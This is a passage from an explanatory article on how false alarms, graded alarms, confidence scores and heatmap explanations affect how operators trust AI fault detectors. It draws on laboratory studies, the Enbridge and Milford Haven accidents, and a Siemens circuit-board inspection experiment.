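People with the false-alarm-prone aid were slower and less accurate than people with no aid. They also tracked the ball worse than the perfect-aid group while their aid was silent. They were watching a gauge they could have ignored, because the aid's silence was never wrong. Misses did not slow the response to alarms. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage both compliance with alarms and reliance on silence, and do more harm overall than misses. They suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and so come to think of the whole aid as error-prone. They also point out that the false-alarm group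 was interrupted far more often. The design gave it 72 alarms, against 8 in the miss-prone group.

This doesn't prove that strict thresholds are better. Participants overlooked only 5% of the failures that the miss-prone aid failed to flag, but they watched the gauge closely because they knew the aid missed failures and because a failure came in every other trial. No operator will watch a pump that closely when 99 machine-days out of 100 are uneventful, so the three faults that the strict setting misses may well continue until something breaks. Each group also had only eight people, and one was dropped from the miss-prone group. The difference in tracking between the two imperfect aids could have been due to chance.

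The "false-alarm-prone" aid gave 40 real alarms and 32 false ones, so it was right 56% of the time when it sounded, about the same as the strict setting's 59%. An alarm that a plant would consider fairly trustworthy therefore left people in the laboratory worse off than having no alarm. The sensitive setting's alarms were right 15% of the time, a lower rate than any that Dixon and colleagues or Bliss and colleagues tested.

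However, the students could look at the gauge before deciding, so they accepted 93% of the real alarms and only 35% of the false ones. If pump operators could sort alarms that well from the vibration trace, they would still find about 8.4 of the 9 real faults caught by the sensitive setting, with 17 needless inspections and some delay. The effort needed for a first look is therefore crucial. Operators can live with many false alarms if a look takes a few seconds, but they are more likely to start guessing if the only way to check is to open the housing.

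### Results that do not fit

The cry-wolf effect does not appear in every experiment. In driving simulators, collision warnings with a false-alarm rate above 20% have still shortened braking times compared with no warning. Other simulator studies found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In one, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a critical event. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) lists these results and adds two experiments with dashcam videos.

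In the first experiment, 46 drivers watched videos that all contained a hazard. In the block with warnings, a fifth of the trials had no warning, but there were no false alarms. Drivers located hazards faster with a warning than without. In the second experiment, only half the videos contained a hazard. For some of the 48 drivers, 80% of the warnings were right, and for the others, 50% were. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with warnings than without. A simple cry-wolf account and probability matching would both predict a larger benefit at 80% than at 50%.

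Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms may explain the disagreement. Several of the studies that found little harm gave each driver eight or fewer false alarms in a session, while Song and Wolfe's drivers got at least 20. If the number of false alarms matters as well as their share, the size of the site matters too. At the sensitive setting, a crew with 20 machines would get about one false alarm a day, and a crew with 1,000 would get about 50. But the second experiment also changed how common hazards were, and the drivers were already 93% accurate at locating hazards, so warnings could not have helped them much.

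Misses may also lower compliance more than Dixon and colleagues found. In another experiment, with aids between 55% and 100% reliable, misses lowered compliance, though less than they lowered reliance on silence. People also sometimes use a mediocre system. Half of Wiczorek and Meyer's participants had an alarm system that was right 70% of the time and was designed to be worse at the task than they were. They still used it, even when told after each decision whether they had been right.

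The evidence suggests that operators generally respond less as false alarms accumulate, but it can't be used to predict how much they would respond at a predictive value of 15%. The safest course is to try both settings with the plant's own operators and measure how many alarms they check.

### When there is time for a second look

How an operator should respond also depends on how fast the hazard develops. Venger and Dozortsev (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a process facility, its operator and an AI system that warned of accidents up to two steps ahead. No people took part. The process state started at 50 and drifted at random, and a value above 100 meant disaster. When an alarm came, the simulated operator compared its own rough estimate of the state with two limits to decide whether to carry on, take another look or shut down.

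In the milder scenario, threats were rare (1.4 per 1,000 steps), the AI system never missed one, and the operator could judge the process accurately. The best policy was to continue despite an alarm if the operator's estimate was 75 or below, look again between 75 and 85, and shut down above 85. In the harsher scenario, danger built up faster and more often (2.6 threats per 1,000 steps), the operator's estimates were less accurate, and the system withheld its warning at random on a fifth of the steps. The best limits fell to 60 and 70. When the penalty for a second look was 50 points instead of 1, the best policy was to skip it and shut down above 65.

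In the harsher scenario, a simulated operator who completely trusted the system's silence had 0.11 accidents per 1,000 steps even with the most cautious response to alarms, over twice the limit that Venger and Dozortsev allowed. The operator met the limit only after the researchers cut trust in silence to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The simulation shows that no single response suits every process, but its numbers don't carry over to a plant. Venger and Dozortsev changed several conditions at once between scenarios, so the effect of onset speed alone is unknown, and they kept the false-alarm setting at 30% throughout. They also gave the operator 100 points for each false alarm correctly overridden, whereas plants don't reward operators for ignoring alarms. With an alarm on roughly every fourth step, these bonuses made up most of the score, which favours bold policies.

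When a bearing wears out over days, a plant has time for a second check, which can avoid part of the trade-off between the two settings. Suppose an operator takes a handheld reading after each of the sensitive setting's 58.5 alarms, and the reading confirms 95% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. A fitter would get about 8.6 real cases and 5 false ones, a predictive value of 63%. That catches more faults than the strict setting, with the same number of needless strip-downs. It works only if the handheld meter makes different mistakes from the detector and operators take all 58 readings. Some detectors do part of this sorting themselves, by giving graded alarms or abstaining and passing the case to a person. If a compressor can fail within seconds of the alarm, there is no time for a second check, so the alarm has to be credible enough for the operator to act on it at once.

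### Enbridge Line 6B: alarms that operators explained away

Two industrial accidents show what happens when operators discount alarms and when they cannot keep up with them. The alarms came from conventional leak-detection and process-control systems, not AI, but the operators faced the same decisions they would face with an AI detector.

On 25 July 2010 at 5:58 p.m., Enbridge's crude-oil pipeline Line 6B ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, during the last stages of a planned shutdown. PHMSA (2012), the US pipeline safety regulator, found that staff at the control centre in Edmonton received multiple alarms as soon as the pipe failed but did not follow their procedure for a suspected leak. They attributed the alarms to column separation, a gap in the oil inside the pipe that extra pumping can close. Michigan Public (2012) reports that they restarted the broken line twice, pumping oil into it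 for an hour the first time and for at least 45 minutes the second.

According to Canada's National Energy Board, the control room learned of the rupture from a telephone call to its emergency line at 11:17 the next morning. By then more than 17 hours had passed. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) puts the spill at 843,444 gallons, 81% of it from the two restarts. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

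The operators' explanation had some basis. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* lists three column separations on Line 6B in the previous 12 months, the latest about a month before the rupture. It also quotes Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert not directly involved in the investigation, as saying that such alarms are false 99 times out of 100 and that leaks are much harder to detect when the line isn't full of liquid. If his figure, which is an estimate from experience rather than a count, is roughly right, anyone who heard the first alarm would have been correct to think a leak unlikely.

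Stopping can be justified even when a leak is unlikely. Under the cost rule, if one alarm in 100 is real and a leak costs $767 million, keeping the line shut after every alarm is worthwhile if each needless stop costs less than about $7.7 million. The true limit is lower because some oil would have escaped even after a prompt response. Extra pumping should have closed a gap in the oil, so when the first restart did not clearly do so, the operators had further evidence of a leak, but they pumped again.

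A higher predictive value might have made the leak alarms harder to dismiss. It would not have solved the whole problem, since the NTSB also examined training, teamwork and a tolerance for departures from procedure. Operators can guard against such dismissals by deciding in advance what would disprove the harmless explanation. An operator who blames an alarm from the pump on a loose sensor could note that the alarm should clear once a fitter tightens the mounting, and treat the bearing as failing if it doesn't.

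### Milford Haven: too many alarms to read

The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 had a different cause. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The screens gave operators no overview of the process, and there were too many alarms for them to respond to effectively. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the control room received 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

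At that rate, it hardly matters whether operators trust the alarms. A single blocked outlet can push dozens of levels, pressures and flows out of range. Every resulting alarm is real, but nobody can find the one that matters. The operators at Milford Haven had only seconds per alarm, whereas those on Line 6B had 17 hours but the wrong explanation. Making alarms right more often addresses distrust, but addressing overload means reducing the total number of alarms, for example by suppressing those that merely follow from an earlier one, and providing displays that show the state of the whole process.

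Two widely used guides set targets for the number of alarms per operator. EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association in Britain, has long classed an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. It lists fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable, whereas Milford Haven's operators got about 250 in ten minutes. The 2016 edition of the American standard ISA-18.2 lists an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage. It also recommends that fewer than about 1% of ten-minute periods contain more than ten alarms.

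Both guides also advise giving alarms priorities, so that the urgent ones stand out. There is less evidence than one might expect that this helps during a flood of alarms. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested 92 volunteers in three emergencies in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Some saw alarms coloured by priority, while others saw them all in white. The group with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups did, but the paper leaves performance to later analysis, so these ratings don't show whether the group handled the emergencies any better.

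The rate targets are also a poor guide to whether operators will believe an alarm. If one operator looks after 1,000 machines, the sensitive setting produces about 58 alarms a day, or one every 25 minutes. That is well within both guides' averages, although it uses about 40% of the allowance before counting alarms from any other system in the plant. Yet 85% of those alarms would be false, and an operator who responded only as often as alarms were real, about 15% of the time, would miss more than eight of the ten faults.

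## Showing how sure the system is

An operator with 58 alarms, nine of them real, could choose among them better if the display showed how strong the evidence for each one was. The detector usually has that information. It calculates a number from each reading and compares it with the threshold, and a yes/no alarm shows only which side of the threshold the number fell on. Designers can show more of the number, or they can tell operators how the detector has performed in the past:

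| Form | Example for the pump | What the operator can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no alarm | "Bearing fault" | Leave the pump alone until an alarm sounds |
| Graded alarm | "Possible bearing fault" | Choose which alarms to check first and which need a second reading |
| Numerical score | "Bearing fault: 35%" | Act at a lower score on machines where a failure would cost more, and combine the score with other evidence |
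| Stated overall accuracy | "Finds 90% of faults; 15% of alarms are real" | Start with a realistic level of trust before having any experience of the detector |
| Stated weaknesses | "Unreliable on gearboxes and during start-up" | Check certain machines even when the score is reassuring or the detector is silent |

A stated accuracy is the same for every alarm, so it can't help an operator tell a strong alarm from a weak one.

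### Graded alarms

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed "likelihood" alarms in 1988. In the simplest version, the detector has a second threshold above the first. A reading between the two triggers a warning that a fault is possible, and a reading above both triggers an alarm that a fault is probable. Sorkin and his co-authors also divided the silent state into a more certain and a less certain level. Their experiment, with only four participants, found a benefit only under high workload.

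In a larger test, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, had 60 people work in a simulated chemical plant, where they calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty. For half the participants, the system gave 68 identical alarms, 43% of them real. For the other half, it divided the same 68 into 16 alarms (88% real) and 52 warnings (29% real).

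Participants with the yes/no system repaired the container after about two-thirds of its alarms. Those with the graded system did so after 99% of the alarms but only 31% of the warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. They also trusted their system more, perhaps because a false warning had only suggested that something might be wrong.

Some participants could also open a picture that showed whether the container was faulty. The group with the yes/no system opened it for 92% of the alarms. The group with the graded system opened it for 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the alarms, and for the other alarms they mostly repaired the container straight away. Both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but the graded group completed more orders.

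For the bearing detector, engineers can use the sensitive setting as the lower threshold and the strict setting as the upper one. The 1,000 machine-days then divide like this:

| | Machine-days | Real faults | Share with a real fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probable" alarm | 12 | 7 | 59% |
| "Possible" alarm | 46.5 | 2 | 4.3% |
| Silence | 941.5 | 1 | 0.1% |

The detector is no better at finding faults than before, but a fitter who starts with the 12 "probable" alarms quickly reaches seven of the ten faults. Operators who check all 12 and only 4.3% of the "possible" alarms catch about 7.1 faults. When all 58.5 alarms looked the same and operators checked a share equal to the alarms' predictive value, they caught 1.4.

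The grades can also reduce the number of second readings. If operators use the same handheld meter as before, but only after "possible" alarms, they take about 46 readings instead of 58. A fitter then finds 8.9 of the faults but opens about nine sound machines instead of five. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long a strip-down takes and how urgent the "probable" cases are.

Operators may now neglect the two real faults among the "possible" alarms. These faults give weak signals, as with early wear or a kind of damage the detector picks up poorly. Early wear will probably move up to "probable" as it grows, so ignoring it mainly delays the response. But a fault that the detector picks up poorly may stay at "possible" until the machine fails. If operators ignore every "possible" alarm, they miss three faults, as they would at the strict setting.

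*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested 44 students in a simulated plant, comparing a yes/no alarm with systems that had two or three grades of alert. With three grades, participants responded to all 16 alarms, 12 of the 18 middle warnings and one of the 34 lowest warnings, 18% of which were real. Grading reduced needless repairs but had no detectable effect on misses. If participants chose at random within each grade, their response rates imply that they repaired about 16 of the 30 faulty containers with the yes/no alarm, 17 with two grades and 20 with three. Groups of about 15 people may have been too small to confirm that difference.

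Ignoring the lowest warnings was also the right choice in that experiment, because students lost the same two points for a missed fault as for a needless repair. A repair was therefore worthwhile only if the container was more likely faulty than not. A plant where a miss costs 50 times as much as a check should check any alarm with more than a 2% chance of being a real fault, which includes the average "possible" alarm at 4.3%. Operators who know those costs may neglect low warnings less than the students did, but a rule would be safer. For example, the site could require a handheld reading on the next round after any "possible" alarm, and send a fitter if the same machine gives one three days running. Some repeats will come from a machine's harmless quirks, so three warnings from the same machine are weaker evidence than three independent ones.

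Likelihood grades also need to look different from the alarm priorities that plants use. A "possible" leak of toxic gas is unlikely but urgent. If yellow means "low priority" in the control room, operators may think a leak marked "possible" in yellow can wait.

### When grades do not help

A stricter yes/no alarm may work better than a graded one when operators have no way to check. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) gave each of 60 students one of four systems in the simulated plant: a yes/no alarm with a low threshold, a stricter one with a higher threshold, a system with two grades of alert, or one with three. Participants with the stricter yes/no alarm made the best decisions and missed the fewest faults, even though its higher threshold meant that the alarm itself failed to flag more of them. About 69% of its alarms were real, and every participant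 who used it responded to all of them. Most people with the low-threshold alarm responded to only some of its alarms, and they missed more faults this way than the extra sensitivity helped them catch.

Most participants with three grades ignored the lowest warnings, and half responded to nearly all of the middle ones. In effect, they used the graded system as a strict yes/no alarm. This supports the strict setting for machines like the compressor that can fail within seconds. The evidence is weaker for a slowly wearing bearing, because the students had nothing to check and three containers in ten were faulty.

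In one small experiment, people did worse when an accurate aid showed how sure it was. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) tested 18 graduate students who searched baggage images for weapons with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each student used both a yes/no version and a version with four messages, from "Danger" to "Safe". Performance did not differ significantly between the versions at 70% or 80%. At 90%, students did worse with the four messages, and their sensitivity (d′) of 1.87 was well below the aid's own 2.56. The hedged messages may have led them to overrule good advice, but the result needs repeating because only six people were tested at each accuracy level.

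### What a number adds

With a numerical score, the operator can apply the cost rule to each machine separately, whereas a graded alarm uses the same boundary for all of them. If one pump has a spare already connected, a failure may cost only nine times as much as a check, so that pump is worth checking at scores above 10%. A pump without a spare may be worth checking above 2%.

Operators can also add evidence that the detector lacks. Suppose the score is 10% and the fitter reports that the bearing housing is hot, which on this site is five times as common with failing bearings as with sound ones. The odds of failure rise from 1:9 to 5:9, or about 36%. This assumes that heat and vibration are separate pieces of evidence. Few people would do the calculation in their heads during a shift, and *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people often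 reason badly with probabilities, for example by ignoring base rates. A plant could build such adjustments into the display or print them on a card.

None of this works if "10%" does not mean that about one such alarm in ten is real.

### Testing the scores

To find out whether scores are calibrated, engineers compare them with what fitters found:

1. Collect past alarms that fitters confirmed or ruled out, leaving out any cases that the supplier used to train or tune the model.
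2. Sort the alarms into bins by score.
3. In each bin, compare the average score with the share of alarms that were real.
4. Average the gaps, ignoring their direction and weighting each by the number of alarms in its bin.

The result is the expected calibration error. Here is an example with 200 alarms:

| Average score | Alarms | Real faults | Observed share | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
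| 10% | 100 | 14 | 14% | 4 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 30% | 0 |
| 60% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 20 |
| 90% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 25 |

expected calibration error = (100 × 4 + 50 × 0 + 30 × 20 + 20 × 25) ÷ 200 = 7.5 percentage points

The average error is 7.5 points, but scores in the top bin, where operators are most likely to act without checking, are 25 points too high. Engineers should therefore look at the error in each bin as well as the average, and ask which cases the average includes. If the supplier includes the silent machine-days, nearly all of which correctly score close to zero, the same detector could have an average error of less than half a point.

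In a small bin, the observed share can differ from the score by chance. With 20 alarms and perfectly calibrated scores of 90%, the gap would typically be about 5 points. A gap of 25 points is too large to explain by chance, since the exact 95% interval for 13 out of 20 runs from 41% to 85%, which excludes 90%. Fitters rarely open a machine with a low score, so there is little data on the low bins. Engineers can collect more by having fitters inspect a random sample of the low-scoring alarms.

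Once the engineers have enough cases, they can replace each displayed score with the share of alarms at that score that turned out to be real, so that "90%" becomes "65%" or "13 of 20 alarms like this were real". But calibrated scores can still be useless. A detector that gave every machine-day the plant's base rate of 1% as its score would be perfectly calibrated, but operators couldn't use it to choose which pump to inspect.

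### Why scores fail when conditions change

A confidence score comes from the same model as the prediction. In a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the score is the average of the trees' votes. In a neural network, it usually comes from a final step that divides 100% among the possible answers. Behzad and colleagues point out that neither calculation includes information about why the prediction might be wrong. If "sound" and "failing" are the only possible answers, their scores must add up to 100% even when the reading resembles nothing in the training data.

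A model's scores can stay as high as before when a change in the plant makes them wrong, so an operator watching them gets no hint that anything has changed. If a camera system learned to find scratches on matt castings and the plant changes to a shinier alloy, it may mistake reflections for scratches and give them high defect scores. A lamp that dims with age may hide real scratches, so that bad parts pass with a score of 98% for "good". A vibration sensor on a new mounting may pick up less of the high-frequency signal that worn bearings give off, so that failing bearings look like the healthy ones from training.

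Scores also become inaccurate when faults become rarer, even if the equipment and sensors stay the same. A calibrated score of 60% means the odds of a fault are 3 to 2. If better maintenance halves the number of faults, the odds for the same reading also halve, and the true probability of a fault is about 43%.

Some systems add a second number for how familiar the case is. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used a skin-cancer classifier with a "reliability score", which compares the model's internal processing of a new photograph with its processing of similar training images. In one example, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11, so the high melanoma score was for an unfamiliar image. The study also showed some participants that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the output a great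 deal.

All of their participants saw the reliability score, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. A plant that has one should test it on its own changes, for instance by photographing the same parts under old and new lamps. Without such a score, the safest assumption is that a change of material, lighting or sensor has made the confidence scores unreliable until engineers have repeated the calibration test. (Setting a system to refuse unfamiliar cases is a further step, which limits what it may advise.)

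### Experiments with scores for each case

Behzad and colleagues credit an earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) with showing that confidence scores help people calibrate their trust. Their own study added cases in which the score was misleading. They recruited 272 adults online, with no expertise required, to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 more and learned after every decision whether it was right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

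| What participants saw | Average share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, after a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The answer and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. They also scored slightly above the 80% anyone could get by always following the AI. However, Behzad and colleagues collected the data from the group without AI separately, so differences between the two sets of participants could explain part of the gain.

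Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight wrong answers so that half had suitably low confidence scores and half had misleadingly high ones. Compared with people who saw only the answers, those who also saw the scores were less likely to follow the wrong answers with low scores, but more likely to follow the wrong answers with high scores. People therefore used the scores much as designers would hope, even when the scores were misleading. After a change of sensor or lighting, when many wrong outputs may carry high scores, operators could make worse decisions with confidence scores than without them.

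### Telling operators how accurate the system is

In the same experiment, telling people that the AI was 80% accurate made them follow it more often. The odds of following its right answers rose by about 32% and the odds of following its wrong ones by about 33%, although the second increase could have been due to chance. People did not get better at choosing when to follow the AI, which is what one would expect when the accuracy figure is the same for every case.

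Disclosure had worse effects in a laboratory version of breast-cancer screening. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) tested 645 people without medical training on 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. An aid drew red boxes around suspicious areas and marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group. Half of the groups with an aid knew this figure, and a further group had no aid.

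When the aid found 33% or 67% of cancers, participants who were told that figure raised more false alarms than those who were not. When the aid found 83%, knowing the figure made no difference to false alarms. It made no difference to missed cancers with any of the three aids. Across all three, participants who knew the figure were worse at distinguishing cancers from healthy tissue.

Kunar and colleagues suggest that disclosure may have caused over-trust, or that people may have stopped using the aid once they learned how poor it was. Their comparison with unaided participants fits the second explanation better. People who knew they had one of the two weaker aids performed about the same as people with no aid, while those who had the 33% aid without knowing its accuracy gave fewer false alarms than the unaided group. Disclosure seems to have removed a benefit of the aid rather than made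 people perform worse than they would have without it. But the researchers did not ask participants how much they trusted the aid, so this remains a guess.

The figure was also easy to misread. The 83% was the aid's detection rate, but its predictive value was only 10 out of 58, or 17%, because the aid also marked 47 healthy images. An operator who hears that a detector is "90% accurate" could make the same mistake and expect nine in ten alarms to be real.

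Overall accuracy is even less informative when faults are rare. At the sensitive setting, the bearing detector is right on about 95% of machine-days, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99%. A plant should instead give operators two counts from its own records, such as "the detector found 9 of the last 10 faults" and "9 of its last 58 alarms were real". Operators can use the first to judge how far to rely on the absence of an alarm, and the second to decide how to treat an alarm.

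### Telling operators where the system fails

A list of the system's weaknesses can help in cases where its confidence scores are wrong, because operators can often see for themselves when a listed condition applies, such as when a pump is starting up or the machine is a gearbox. There is still little evidence that such lists change what people do.

Behzad and colleagues showed one group of participants how accurate the AI was on similar people. To do this, they trained a second model to predict where the first would fail and used it to sort the cases into categories. A participant might see that the AI was 80% accurate overall and 82.5% accurate for people like the one in the case. Participants shown this information followed wrong answers slightly less often than those shown confidence scores, but the difference was not significant. The second model was only 66% accurate at predicting the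 first one's errors. Ratings of whether the AI "knows its own limitations" also did not differ between the groups.

Ventura and colleagues tested a general warning given in advance. They recruited 418 people in the UK, without selecting for medical expertise, and had each person rate the classifier's output on 15 photographs. Beforehand, different groups saw no examples, only confident examples, only unconfident examples, or one of each. Another group saw one of each and also learned about the effects of rotation, blur and brightness.

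This warning had no effect on overall trust in the system once Ventura and colleagues controlled for differences such as people's general tendency to trust. It changed ratings of individual cases compared with the group that saw no examples, but brought them closer to the classifier's real performance on only some of the measures. Confident and unconfident examples led to similar ratings. Participants rated the outputs without having to act on them, so the study can't show whether the warning would have changed reliance.

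The ratings also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the classifier's performance, and the introduction added only 3%. Part of that gap probably arose because performance differed from set to set, so the distance would have varied even if everyone had given the same rating. For the ratings themselves, the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%.

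Participants also never learned the correct diagnoses, so it isn't surprising that they didn't improve. Wiczorek and Meyer found that when an alarm system was right 90% of the time, students who saw after each decision whether they had been right trusted the system more, used it more and made better decisions. A plant that publishes a list of weaknesses could give operators similar feedback by adding what fitters found in each condition. For example, it could replace "Unreliable during start-up" with "1 of the last 20 start-up alarms was real" and show this next to the alarm while the pump is starting.

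## Explaining a recommendation

If only one of the last 20 start-up alarms was real, an operator has good reason to doubt the next one, but can't tell from that record whether it is real. To judge that, the operator needs to know what the detector reacted to. An explanation provides this information, for instance by marking the suspicious part of a photograph or naming the readings that raised the score.

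An explanation is worth having if it lets the operator check the advice faster than by redoing the whole task. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) makes this case for inspection work. People who learn only that an AI system has found a fault often search the whole image anyway, so they save no effort, and they often overrule the system when it is right. The paper concludes that designers should make cross-checking quick and reliable.

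Suppose the whole task takes time T, checking the explanation takes t, and a share s of the checks settles nothing, so that the operator has to do the whole task after all. Then

average time = t + s × T

and the explanation saves time only if t is less than (1 − s) × T. If a full diagnosis of the pump takes 60 minutes, a check takes 5 and one check in five settles nothing, the average is 17 minutes. For a circuit board that a worker can inspect in five seconds, an explanation that takes four seconds to check saves nothing.

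The check must also be able to give the operator a reason to reject the advice. An operator who accepts the advice after only glancing at a red patch hasn't checked it.

### Heatmaps, sensor lists and past cases

| Form | Example | Quick check | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | A red patch over one component on a circuit board | Compare that component with a picture of a sound board | Defects elsewhere on the board |
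| List of contributing sensors | "Vibration +17.5 points, housing temperature +12.5" | Take both readings by hand | Damage that no sensor picks up |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier vibration records and what the fitters found | See whether the pump type, speed and load match | Faults of a kind the plant hasn't had before |

There are two main kinds of heatmap. An anomaly heatmap colours each part of a photograph by how much it differs from photographs of faultless products, so engineers can build one without any examples of defects. The other kind colours the areas that most influenced the model's answer. One simple way to find them is to cover each part of the image in turn with a grey square and record how much the output changes. A worker can check an anomaly by comparing it with a faultless product, but an influential area is harder to check because the model may have reacted to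 something real that has nothing to do with a defect, such as a reflection.

Lists of contributing sensors often use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who produced it. Suppose the detector's average score is 5%. Tonight's vibration reading alone would raise it to 15%, the housing temperature alone would raise it to 10%, and the two together raise it to 35%. Vibration adds 10 points if it is counted first and 25 if it is counted after temperature, so its contribution is the average, 17.5. Temperature adds 5 or 20 points, which averages 12.5. The two contributions add up to the full rise of 30 points.

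These numbers show what raised the score but don't identify the fault in the bearing. If the temperature probe is faulty, the list will still give temperature 12.5 points, but a check with a handheld thermometer will reveal the error in a minute. Engineers can make the list easier to test by naming something more specific than "vibration". A damaged outer ring produces a vibration peak at a frequency that depends on the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed. In a simple bearing with eight balls, each a fifth as wide as the circle they run on, and a shaft turning 25 times a second, the peak is at 80 hertz. An analyst can look for this peak with a handheld meter, then slow the pump and see whether its frequency falls in proportion to the shaft speed. If it stays at 80 hertz, the cause is probably something else.

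Past cases can persuade people to accept a recommendation without helping them check it. Examples lowered self-reliance in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, and a display that shows only earlier failures could do the same. It would be safer to also show the most similar records from bearings that turned out to be sound, so that the operator can see what distinguishes sound bearings from failing ones.

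### The Siemens experiment

The best-known test of explanations with production workers took place in the summer of 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave 56 employees with quality-control experience 35 minutes to inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards and approve or reject each one. Twenty-eight of the boards were defective, with missing, wrong or faulty components.

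Every worker saw a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but Senoner and colleagues did not tell them how accurate it was. A random half of the workers also saw an anomaly heatmap. The final sample was 48 workers, 22 with the score alone and 26 with the heatmap as well. They had worked for an average of 13.8 years.

Senoner and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. When defects are rare, approving every board gives high plain accuracy but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

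| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0). Both groups took about five seconds per board, so it didn't slow the workers down. Of the 26 workers who had the heatmap, 19 did better than the AI alone. Few studies of trust in AI have tested people under conditions this close to their real job, with real products and an interface modelled on the one they use at work.

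Senoner and colleagues excluded six workers who ran out of time, five of whom had only the score, but including everyone leaves the gain in balanced accuracy at about 8 points. They also excluded one worker from the heatmap group for unusually poor performance. With that worker included, the gain in defects found falls from 11.0 points to 8.6 and could be due to chance, according to the paper's preprint (2024). One author had funding from Siemens, though the preprint states that the funders had no control over the research.

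### Five wrong outputs

The AI rejected 92.9% of the 28 defective boards, which is 26, so it missed two. A balanced accuracy of 95.6% then fixes the share of the 172 sound boards it passed:

2 × 95.6% − 92.9% = 98.3%, or 169 of 172

It therefore gave five wrong outputs, three false alarms and two misses, which matches the preprint's table of results. The 22 workers without the heatmap made 110 judgements on those five boards and overruled the AI in 95 of them. The 26 with the heatmap overruled it in 126 of 130.

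The difference is therefore 15 errors against 4, all on the same five boards. One difficult board could account for most of it, for instance if 15 of the 22 workers without a heatmap misjudged that board and nobody misjudged the other four. The paper's significance test shows that other workers would probably respond to these boards in the same way, but it can't show that a heatmap would help with five different errors.

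The percentages also allow an estimate of where the gain came from:

| Average errors per worker | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled the AI when it was right (195 boards) | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (5 boards) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total | 13.4 | 2.9 |

About 95% of the improvement came from workers no longer overruling correct outputs. Senoner and colleagues credit the heatmap with helping workers both to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, but overruling wrong outputs more often added only half a board per worker. A worker who copied the AI every time, without checking anything, would have scored 95.6% and gained 7.0 of the 7.7 points.

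The workers with heatmaps clearly did not copy the AI, since they caught nearly all of its errors. But they still approved about two defective boards each, and the AI must have flagged almost all of those. Even experienced inspectors may therefore remain unconvinced of some real defects that a heatmap marks in red.

The preprint also reports a repeat with crowd workers on the same 200 boards, which added a condition without AI. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the heatmap. The heatmap again helped people catch the AI's mistakes. They overruled 79.1% of its wrong outputs with the heatmap and 65.8% with the score. This makes it unlikely that the Siemens result was a fluke of 48 people. However, the crowd workers saw the same five AI errors, so the repeat didn't test the heatmap on new ones.

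### The radiologists

In 2024, Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment online with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The AI was again wrong on five images. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but it did not help the radiologists catch the AI's mistakes:

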